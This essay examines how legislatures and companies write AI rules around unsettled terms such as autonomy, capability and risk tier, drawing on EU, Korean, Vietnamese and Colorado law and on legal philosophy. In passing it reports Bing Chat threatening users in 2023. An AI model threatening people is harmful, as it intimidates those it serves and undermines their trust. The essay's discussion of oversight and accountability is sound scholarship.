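# Making governance decisions about AI before the underlying concepts are settled

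## Why rules about AI rest on unsettled terms

Laws in the European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere, along with AI companies' own safety policies, impose duties that depend on terms such as capability, autonomy, understanding and risk tier. These terms are unsettled because informed people still dispute what they mean, where their boundaries lie or how to measure them. Whoever has to comply must decide what the terms cover, often before any court or standards body has done so.

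Suppose that a company sells an AI office assistant in Europe that reads e-mail, searches files, fills in forms and sends replies with little supervision. One customer uses it to book meeting rooms, another to rank job applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, ranking applicants is a high-risk use and booking rooms is not, so the assistant's classification depends heavily on the use that the company "intends". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as unsettled whether the company's own description determines the intended use or whether authorities may also consider what customers actually do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lean towards a strict reading, under which a system marketed for almost any purpose is high-risk unless the company consistently excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer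 in the terms of service is not enough. But the guidelines are not binding, and the company has to make the first assessment itself. Asking whether the assistant is "autonomous" does not help, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes varying levels of autonomy and sets no minimum, and the law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines as meaning that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

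In May 2026, Colorado changed the trigger of its AI law, the condition that brings the law's duties into force. The 2024 statute regulated "high-risk" AI systems. Its replacement covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law also dropped the duty to conduct impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). A company that had spent two years preparing these assessments no longer had to conduct them, even though its product had not changed.

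### Models, systems, agents and the rules that govern them

A model is the trained core of an AI product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it consists of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5.

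An agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, though Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Gardhouse and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the system must pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. A chatbot that can run one short program, with a person approving each run, is an agent under Anthropic's definition but probably not under theirs.

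The rules repeatedly use two quantities, training compute and benchmark scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare models. Both are stand-ins, meaning measurable quantities that a rule uses in place of the property it is really about. Rules use training compute because more of it tends to produce more capable models, and a developer can count the operations before anyone has tested the model.

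The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. General-purpose models are those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act prohibits some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires only transparency from others and leaves the rest alone. Technical standards were supposed to turn the high-risk requirements into instructions engineers could follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Partly because of these delays, legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in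 regulated products.

The companies' counterpart is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which an AI company states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. It typically names capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The EU has since included a similar document in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider's "Safety and Security Framework" under the code must also describe who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks the risk.

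### What changes when a company picks one meaning

**Capability.** *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, equates an agent's capability with how well it performs on benchmarks. The EU code of practice uses a wider meaning and requires providers to find out what a model can do when it is connected to tools and built into a larger system. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the benchmark definition, a company can test the model alone and report the score. If tools count, it also has to build agents around the model and test those, which costs more and may reveal abilities that the model didn't show alone. Under the comparative definition, whether a model qualifies can change when a competitor releases a stronger one, even if the model itself stays the same.

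**Autonomy.** *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng and colleagues, treats autonomy as a developer's decision about how far an agent is designed to operate without its user. Its five levels are based on whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent that must wait for approval therefore has little autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly uses separate scales for an agent's inherent abilities and the autonomy that people allow it. *Defining AI Agents* finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so the two are often conflated in practice. Anthropic instead studied how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

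If an AI system's autonomy means what it is able to do, a company can reduce it only by shipping a less capable model. If it means what the system is permitted to do, adding an approval button is enough. If it means what the system does in use, it depends on customers' habits, and the same software can be more autonomous in one office than in another.

**Understanding.** South Korea's AI law defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, including "understanding of language" (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2025). This could mean handling language correctly, or having the capacity that people have when they understand a sentence. Luccioni and LaCroix insist in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) that a system may perform a task well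 without having the capacity that the word implies. A translation service in Seoul is plainly AI on the first reading, but its owner could argue on the second that the law does not cover it. A regulator would probably reject that argument because the statute lists understanding as one example among several, but the others include "reasoning" and "judgment", which are open to the same dispute.

**Risk tier.** Scholars count the AI Act's tiers differently. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) has three, while *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) has four. The more consequential disagreement is about what places a system in a given tier. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* finds two ideas of risk in the statute. The legislator fixed the levels in the abstract, by kind of use, but one of the criteria calls for the concrete probability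 of significant harm. A recruitment tool is high risk under the abstract approach, whatever its record. Under the concrete approach, the firm selling it might avoid that tier by showing that harm is unlikely, if anyone can calculate the probability. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that for some AI technologies nobody can. The code of practice instead links tiers to a model's capabilities, and its duties fall on the model's developer rather than on the firm that sells the recruitment tool.

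### Four ways a term can be unsettled

With some terms, people agree about the clear cases but disagree about the borderline ones. *Separating Capability from Permission* ranks agents by ability and finds that those at its level C2 "may qualify" as AI agents, while those at C3 unequivocally do. A regulator could settle the disagreement by setting the threshold at C2 or C3. The choice would be a little arbitrary, but companies could apply it.

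Drawing a precise line does not help when people mean different things by the same word, as they do with "AI". Krafft and others, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical function, whereas policymakers favour ones that compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. Making each one more exact would not resolve this disagreement, so somebody has to choose between the definitions.

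Some terms are hard to measure even when people agree on what they mean. Autonomy would be one of them, even if everyone defined it as the ability to work without human intervention. Anthropic timed how long Claude Code worked before it stopped, and found that the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The company calls this measure imperfect because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so looks less autonomous. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from that period, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The two results don't conflict, because METR's figure is how long the tasks would take a human, under ideal conditions, and Anthropic's is how long the software ran. But a rule that applied to any model that "works alone for more than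 an hour" would have covered the model under METR's figure but not under Anthropic's.

Some definitions fitted the technology when legislators wrote them but fit it less well now. The EU adopted the AI Act before agents were widely used. Its requirement of "accuracy" suits an image classifier, which an engineer can check against labelled pictures. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and managed stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and once proposed to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. Running a shop has no set of correct answers against which to check an agent's decisions. Guidance can fill some of the gaps in the Act. For instance, agents often work in groups, and Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026)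 reports that the Commission would classify linked systems as one when each system's output influences decisions. Other gaps need a new requirement, because no interpretation of "accuracy" will provide a standard for tasks like running a shop.

### How legislatures define AI

Most official definitions of an AI system derive, according to Sun and colleagues, from texts of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Even so, the EU's version covers systems that infer how to produce outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives", while the U.S. Code (2024) refers to "human-defined objectives" and does not mention autonomy. An agent that works out its own intermediate goals easily fits the EU definition, but a lawyer in the United States might first have to trace those goals back to a human instruction to show that the U.S. definition applies.

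East Asian statutes rely more on comparison with people. Vietnam's law, in the English text published by the government newspaper Báo Chính phủ, defines AI by human intellectual capabilities, much as South Korea's does, and then adds a definition of "AI system" that follows the European pattern. Japan's act defines a technology rather than a system, and covers whatever is necessary to substitute artificially for human cognition, inference and judgement, in the wording of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). That definition is extremely broad, but its breadth matters less because the act has no risk tiers and mainly obliges businesses to cooperate with government measures. In Vietnam, by contrast, providers must classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk before deployment, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national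 governance framework*.

Disputes over definitions can continue after a law is enacted. In September 2025, four months before South Korea's law took effect, *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (ITIF, 2025) urged the National Assembly to confine "AI system" to machine learning that works from "parameters unknown to the provider or user". That definition would exclude a loan-scoring program with hand-written rules. Legislatures also define general-purpose AI differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared definitions on six features, such as large scale and variety of tasks. The EU's definitions together include all six features and the United Arab Emirates' include four, while Peru has no definition. The EU defines both general-purpose AI models and systems, while South Korea defines only systems.

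There is good evidence that the term "AI" is loose, but Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they conclude from this that policy intended to govern AI will necessarily fail. Most duties in these statutes apply to something narrower than AI, such as a system that evaluates loan applicants, and a court can often recognise such a system without a theory of intelligence.

### Why someone has to decide anyway

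AI can cause harm before the terms used to govern it are defined. Where no rule assigns responsibility for that harm, the loss stays with whoever suffers it or lacks the power to pass it on. Gardhouse and colleagues point to the United States, where software providers have in some settings shifted the job of managing risk onto end-users, who had little practical control over it.

Courts and regulators must decide cases about AI even when the terms involved are unsettled. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese prosecution over AlienChat, a chatbot application that produced obscene material. The court had to decide whether the fault lay in the underlying model or in the system built around it. It chose the system and convicted the system's developers. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding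 disclosures, which changed the system but may have left the data in the model. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ between these places.

Postponing rules also determines who bears the risk. Until December 2027, an applicant whom the office assistant wrongly ranks last can rely on data protection or discrimination law but not on the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the company that sold the assistant does not have to pay to comply with those rules.

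## What legal theory says about writing rules with unsettled terms

Philosophers of language and law worked on the problem of unsettled terms decades before anyone regulated AI. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher, named one source of the problem "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if people could come across an object for which neither their past use of the word nor any fact about the object determines whether the word applies. Waismann's example was a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. English speakers have never had to decide whether such an animal would still be a cat.

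### Open texture and the vehicle in the park

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can largely remove the difficulty by agreeing on a minimum height for a tall man, such as the 1.835 metres Shapiro and Roberts use. Open texture can't be fixed this way because nobody knows beforehand where the gap will appear. Chemists can define gold very precisely and still not know whether to call a metal gold if it passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. "Mother" is a more realistic example. The word caused little trouble while the woman who carried a child had always produced the egg. Once medicine separated the two roles, it became pointless to ask which woman was the real mother.

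"Developer" has a similar weakness in rules about AI. A duty on "the developer" works well if one company designs, trains and sells a model. If one company trains it, another retrains it on medical records and a third builds the result into hospital software, the word alone does not determine who has the duty. Shapiro and Roberts list three possible responses. People can decide whether the word covers the new case, let it take on several meanings, or coin new terms, as they did with "gestational mother". Some open texture can remain after any of these responses.

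The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law with an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. His examples are much more ordinary than Waismann's cat, and scholars dispute whether the two men were describing the same thing. For a legislator, the difference is mostly one of degree, since a drafter could have thought of roller skates but probably not of the cat.

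*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes the American legal theorist Lon Fuller's 1958 reply to Hart. Fuller held that a rule's wording alone can never determine a legal outcome. His counterexample was a working military truck that local people wanted to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but hardly anyone would think the ban was meant to exclude it. The example shows that even a clear word can produce a bad result and that judges need to know a rule's purpose. It does not show that wording can never determine the outcome, since someone who wants to drive across the park to save time can tell from the wording alone that the ban forbids it.

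Guidance cannot remove the penumbra entirely. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart points out that rules of interpretation also consist of general words, which themselves need interpreting. For example, companies that read the European Commission's draft guidelines will have to work out what counts as excluding high-risk uses "consistently".

Hart traced the uncertainty to two handicaps that all lawmakers share: they do not know every future combination of facts, and they have not fully decided what they want. Better forecasting would help only with the first. A legislature that has never considered AI agents that negotiate contracts has also never decided how much convenience it would give up to keep a person involved, so its drafters cannot settle that question through careful wording.

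*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. This distinction matters when two officials disagree about whether a model is "capable of assisting a cyberattack". They may only lack test results, in which case they should run the test. If they still disagree after seeing the results, they need to decide what counts as assistance.

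### Contested concepts, and terms that are merely ambiguous

Some disputes over words continue because the words express approval and people disagree about what deserves it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested" in 1956, and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. People use these concepts to credit something with a valued achievement, which has several parts that they weigh differently and whose description can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, but all sides trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept. Gallie also required that the competition between them plausibly help to sustain or improve the original achievement, a demanding condition that excludes many words people merely quarrel over.

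"Fair" and "trustworthy", both common in AI policy, meet most of these conditions, though it is hard to name an example of either that everyone accepts. "Understanding" comes closer than the other terms discussed so far. People regard understanding as an achievement, take human understanding as the model, and disagree about whether it requires some kind of experience as well as correct use of language. But a legislature doesn't have to settle that dispute. In a law such as South Korea's, it could stipulate that "understanding of language" means responding correctly to language.

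"AI system", "agent" and "general-purpose AI model" are better examples of open texture. Each term has clear cases, but engineers keep building things that its drafters did not have in mind.

"Autonomy" fits neither category very well. It is ambiguous in the ordinary way, because it can mean ability, permission or actual use. A drafter can choose one meaning and state it, although that meaning will still have some open texture. "Capability" is mostly a measurement problem. Disputes about training compute concern which operations to include and whether the total is a good stand-in. "Risk tier" is a legal invention, and a statute can list what belongs in each tier, but how much harm to tolerate before moving a system up a tier is a value judgement on which people may never agree.

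These differences affect how much a lawmaker gains by waiting. Measurement may improve in a few years, but there's no reason to expect a few years of research to settle what is fair.

### What rules and standards cost

A drafter who expects gaps can still choose how much to decide in advance. Lawyers call a command a rule if its content is fixed beforehand, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves most of the content to whoever later judges the conduct. A reporting duty for every model above a stated amount of training compute is a rule, while one for every model that poses a serious risk is a standard. Open definitions, which lawmakers word broadly on purpose, work in much the same way as standards.

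*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to investigate and decide the matter in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, because each person who wants to comply and each court that hears a case has to work out what the standard requires.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. For *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 20 + 5*n*, so the rule is cheaper beyond 20 cases. If the technology changes and the legislature has to write the rule three times in all, while the wording of the standard can stay the same, the rule costs 300 + *n* and is cheaper only beyond 70 cases. Each rewrite adds 25 cases to the break-even point, because it costs 100 and the rule saves 4 per case.

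| Number of cases | Standard | Rule, written once | Rule, written three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 110 | 310 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 320 |
| 70 | 370 | 170 | 370 |
| 100 | 520 | 200 | 400 |

On these figures, a rule could easily pay for itself in recruitment, where a great many employers may use similar tools. It might never do so for the most advanced models, because only a handful of companies train them and the technology changes quickly. This favours standards for such models, but not conclusively. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when it is easy to find out what it requires. If a single release could do great damage, a rule may therefore be worth writing even if it applies to only ten models.

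Mistakes can also change the result. If the rule relies on a poor proxy that misclassifies one case in ten, and each mistake costs 20, the average cost per case rises by 2. A rule written once then breaks even at 40 cases instead of 20, assuming for simplicity that people applying the standard make no mistakes. Standards become cheaper to apply as decisions accumulate and people can consult them. If the first ten cases under the standard cost 5 each and later ones only 2, a rule that is written once and causes no mistakes needs 50 cases to break even. But old decisions are less helpful after the technology has changed, so this saving will be smallest in the fields where rules need the most rewriting.

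Kaplow's framework treats the costs of compliance as public knowledge, but a company often knows much more than its regulator about what a safety test would cost. Under a standard of "reasonable precautions", the company has a motive to exaggerate that cost. A fixed rule gives it less opportunity to do so.

The example also assumes that the legislature rewrites an outdated rule. If it doesn't, it saves the 100, but companies and the public keep bearing the cost of the errors. A revision clause, which requires or allows an update without a new law, makes rewriting cheaper. If the two later versions cost 20 each instead of 100, the rule costs 140 + *n* and breaks even at 30 cases.

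### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in the 1990s that people can often settle a legal question without settling the theory behind it. For example, they may all support protecting endangered species, although some value the species for their own sake and others hope to get medicines from them. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. It differs from cases where people agree on an abstract principle, such as equality, but disagree about almost every application.

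In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using such agreements in AI policy to bridge two loosely separate groups, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, the other with the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Their proposal applies where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups might support restraint in publishing research that could be misused, one because of criminals and disinformation, the other because of the eventual release of very advanced systems. Stix and Maas regard these agreements as a stopgap and warn that one could prove brittle, or could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy.

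How brittle such an agreement is depends largely on borderline cases. Suppose both groups support a law requiring a person to approve every important action of a "highly autonomous" agent. The first group wants to protect the public from unfair decisions, and the second wants to keep AI under human control, but neither reason goes into the statute. A benefits office then buys an agent that decides claims, and an official approves each decision after looking at it for two seconds. A laboratory lets an agent design and run experiments on the laboratory's computers for a week, with no effect on the public. The first group is alarmed by the benefits office and sees little wrong at the laboratory, while the second is much more worried about the laboratory.

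A judge who is unsure what a word means will often look to the purpose of the rule, as Fuller recommended. Here the legislators agreed on the rule without agreeing on its purpose, so the judge lacks that usual guide. The judge has to favor one group's reason for the rule, and the other group can fairly complain that it never voted for that reason.

This does not defeat the proposal, because many cases will not be borderline. Both groups would want human approval for an agent that moves customers' savings around unattended, and a law that covers such agents properly is worth having. Courts can also decide doubtful cases one at a time by comparing each with earlier ones, roughly as Sunstein thought judges should. That is less helpful to a company, which has to decide before it releases a product.

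Stix and Maas advise keeping agreements close to concrete policies. In their example, a certification scheme that specifies safety tests is precise enough to act on, while a principle that developers should ensure responsible development may only hide the disagreement. The parties could go further than this advice by writing down examples they all accept, naming a body to decide doubtful cases and setting a date for reopening the agreement. They would still have to argue about their reasons eventually, but they would know when and where, and companies would have some warning.

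### Improving a concept while using it

Incompletely theorized agreements leave a disputed concept as it is, whereas what the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap called explication replaces a loose concept with an exact one for a particular purpose. The new concept should resemble the old one, be exact and fruitful, and be as simple as the other requirements allow. It can resemble the old one less if that makes it more fruitful. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which included whales, with a narrower one whose members have far more in common.

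A fruitful concept in science supports many general laws, and in legislation it would group together the systems that need the same safeguards. Shapiro and Roberts observe that cooks class tomatoes with lettuce while biologists class them with oranges, and the grouping can reasonably differ between laws for the same reason. Defining autonomy as the length of time an agent runs without human input would be exact and simple, but probably not fruitful. Given Anthropic's caveat about faster models, the definition could place the more powerful of two agents in the less regulated group.

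Explication is harder when nobody has a reliable way to test the new concept. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied such a case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). An investigator needs a thermometer to find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but cannot trust a mercury thermometer without already knowing that mercury expands evenly.

On Chang's account, people escaped this circle gradually. They began with the sensations of hot and cold, then built simple instruments in which air or liquid rose and fell. These had no numbers, but they matched touch in the obvious cases, so people trusted them over touch in others, such as lukewarm water that feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a warm one. To make a numerical scale, investigators needed fixed points. They chose the boiling point of water, but then found that water does not always boil at the same temperature.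 In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from water and heated it above 110 °C before it boiled. The temperature of the steam over boiling water was much steadier, so investigators used that instead.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming that any of them was correct. He required only that instruments of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then developed a theoretical definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and physicists used it to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which investigators provisionally accept an imperfect standard and use what they learn with it to improve it.

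Lawmakers can do some of what made this work. They can start from clear cases, as the first instrument makers started from ice and fire. A regulator could also use something like Regnault's test by having several assessors classify the same systems and checking whether they agree. This does not require knowing the right classification. Frequent disagreement would show that the definition needed work, though agreement would not prove that it was good.

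Other features of thermometry are missing here. Regnault could repeat a comparison many times at modest cost, and a wrong result harmed almost nobody. But a court may wait years for a suitable case, and then somebody loses money or a job because of the ruling. Water also boils in the same way whatever scale people adopt, whereas a company that knows where a threshold lies can redesign its product to stay below it, so regulating changes what the regulator is trying to measure. And AI changes between measurements, while physicists had more than two centuries to study the same phenomenon.

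Perhaps the most serious difference is how willing people are to change. Physicists wanted a better scale and could recalculate old readings when they got one. Companies and individuals make plans that rely on a legal definition, and some of them benefit from its defects. The loop could still work for technical standards, which experts can revise fairly often and test against many systems. It is much less likely to work for a definition that only a legislature can amend, unless something forces the legislature to look at the evidence again.

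### Finding out what has gone wrong

A rule can fail for reasons that a better definition would not fix. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) identifies four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change. A new activity may need a special law. It may be unclear how existing law applies to the activity. Existing rules may inappropriately include or exclude it because they were written without it in mind. Or the premise that once justified a rule may no longer hold. Her companion essay, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), uses assisted reproduction to illustrate the difference between an uncertain rule and one that is too broad. Lawyers were uncertain whether an embryo outside the body was a person, property or something else. But when a court held that a woman who used donor sperm had committed adultery, the problem was that the rule covered conduct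 it should not have.

Legal uncertainty here means uncertainty about the legal consequences of known conduct, not about what happened or whether a case will settle. Bennett Moses suggests that the law is uncertain if lawyers are not close to a consensus about those consequences, or if there are powerful legal arguments for more than one answer. The dispute over the "intended" use of an AI office assistant seems to qualify. The AI Act's accuracy requirement, applied to an agent that runs a shop, is instead an example of a rule whose premise no longer holds.

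She also warns against exaggerating these problems. Most old laws apply to new technology without confusion. A Massachusetts court, for example, had little difficulty treating a name typed at the end of an e-mail as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. Many questions about AI are probably like this. Using a chatbot to commit fraud does not create a new legal problem.

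Some drafters try to prevent legal problems by using "technology-neutral" wording, which does not mention any particular technology. Bennett Moses argues that this wording may treat existing technologies fairly but cannot guarantee good results as technology changes. She puts more emphasis on the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that can notice a problem and respond to it.

*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) divides legal uncertainties into three types, one of which concerns who should respond. Application uncertainties concern whether and how existing law applies, and include gaps and overlaps between laws. Normative uncertainties arise when the law may no longer achieve its aims, because it covers too little or too much or because the aims have changed. Institutional uncertainties concern which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to act. For instance, if a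 bank's AI agent wrongly refuses a loan, the banking supervisor, the data protection authority and an AI regulator might each have a claim to decide the matter, and even a perfect definition of "agent" would not determine which of them should.

Crootof and Ard also offer a reason why some early mistakes last. A permissive starting point leaves the people harmed by a technology to press for new rules, while a precautionary one leaves those who profit from it to press for exemptions. Each group's chances depend on how numerous, concentrated and politically powerful it is. If a definition of AI is too broad, a few companies bear a large and visible cost and can pay lawyers to seek a change. If it is too narrow, the harm may fall on thousands of rejected applicants, most of whom never learn that software was involved. This suggests that legislatures will correct broad definitions sooner than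 narrow ones. Colorado replaced its 2024 statute with a narrower one, which is consistent with this, but a single example is weak evidence.

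## The arguments for acting now, waiting, or avoiding the disputed term

A legislature that faces an unsettled term can leave the problem to general law, wait for better evidence, take precautions, adopt a definition it expects to revise, or write its rule without the term. Each option has serious defenders, who disagree partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about how easily a legislature can undo an early mistake.

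### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in 1980. People can still change the course of a new technology, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". In 1900 a city could easily have restricted cars, but few people foresaw the traffic and suburbs that would follow. Residents can now see these effects, but many live too far from work to give up driving.

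Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find that writers often cite the dilemma but pay less attention to Collingridge's remedies. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be discovered quickly and have a low "control cost", his term for the cost of remedying them. He also advised keeping alternatives available. For example, many small power stations leave a country more options than a few huge ones, but lose some economies of scale.

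Legal definitions differ in the same way. A threshold that an agency can amend is usually easier to correct than one that only a legislature can change. But somebody still has to notice that the threshold is wrong. Collingridge wanted people outside government and industry to help find such errors, but Genus and Stirling object that he did not explain how to identify the people affected or give them real influence.

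### Relying on general law

If early laws are hard to correct, legislators can choose not to write them. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the ordinary law of negligence, defective products, defamation and fraud already covers most of the harm AI might do. Courts can apply this law without deciding whether a machine is autonomous or understands anything.

Dickinson's best example is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Under American law as Dickinson describes it, the author of a statement doesn't have to be human. A court would ask whether the company published something false and damaging and was at fault, perhaps because it designed the product badly or kept publishing the statement after learning it was false. He compares this with a 1983 Georgia case about a phone book that misprinted a car repair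 shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

Accidents are harder. Suppose that a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause might lie in the code, the training data or an interaction between several parts, and Dickinson acknowledges that the injured person may be unable to prove that anyone was careless. He lists several ways in which the law could respond:

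- It could leave the loss with the injured person, who may have insurance.
- It could make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault.
- It could presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that normally results from it. A federal court in California let claims over sudden acceleration proceed against Toyota even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a particular software bug.
- It could treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and machines that do the same task, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed.

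These options make it hard to argue that AI leaves courts powerless. However, most of them apply only after somebody has been hurt. They also work best when the injured person knows who caused the harm and the company responsible can afford to pay for it, and neither may be true of a large cyberattack. Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks require rules specific to the technology. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulation, describes existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

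Relying on old law also doesn't end disputes about definitions. Mercatus Center's *The Regulatory Name Game* gives the example of FlyteNow, a company that tried to launch an "Uber for planes". The US aviation regulator reinterpreted its existing definition of a common carrier and prohibited the service. Some cities similarly applied rules on bicycle rental or street vending to electric scooters. General liability law can also discourage innovation when its reach is uncertain. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Dickinson's position is therefore strongest for familiar kinds of individual injury, and much weaker for harm that a government wants to prevent.

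### Building the evidence first

Other people accept that AI may need new laws but want better evidence before governments commit themselves. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist, and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models. The argument for waiting is that a law based on a mistaken theory of what makes a model dangerous may cost a great deal and protect nobody.

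Advocates of waiting generally still want governments to act in the meantime. By 2025 their proposals included incentives to test models before release, legal protection for outside researchers and better monitoring of harm after release. They also favoured "if-then" arrangements, in which the parties agree in advance how a government will respond if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about when that evidence will appear can still agree on the response.

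Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also difficult to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also complain that five of the seventeen authors of the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to AI companies or other technology businesses. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't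 show that the article's argument is wrong.

In a more useful part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but regard it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. Their fifteen proposals include registering advanced models, assessing their risks and reporting serious incidents. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments.

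Process rules still need a way to determine which companies they cover. Casper and colleagues defend using training compute and development cost until governments can evaluate risks better, arguing that a mistake would only cause some companies to do unnecessary paperwork. That is true when the rule covers a company by mistake, but if it misses a dangerous model, the government receives no report about it and may wrongly conclude that all is well.

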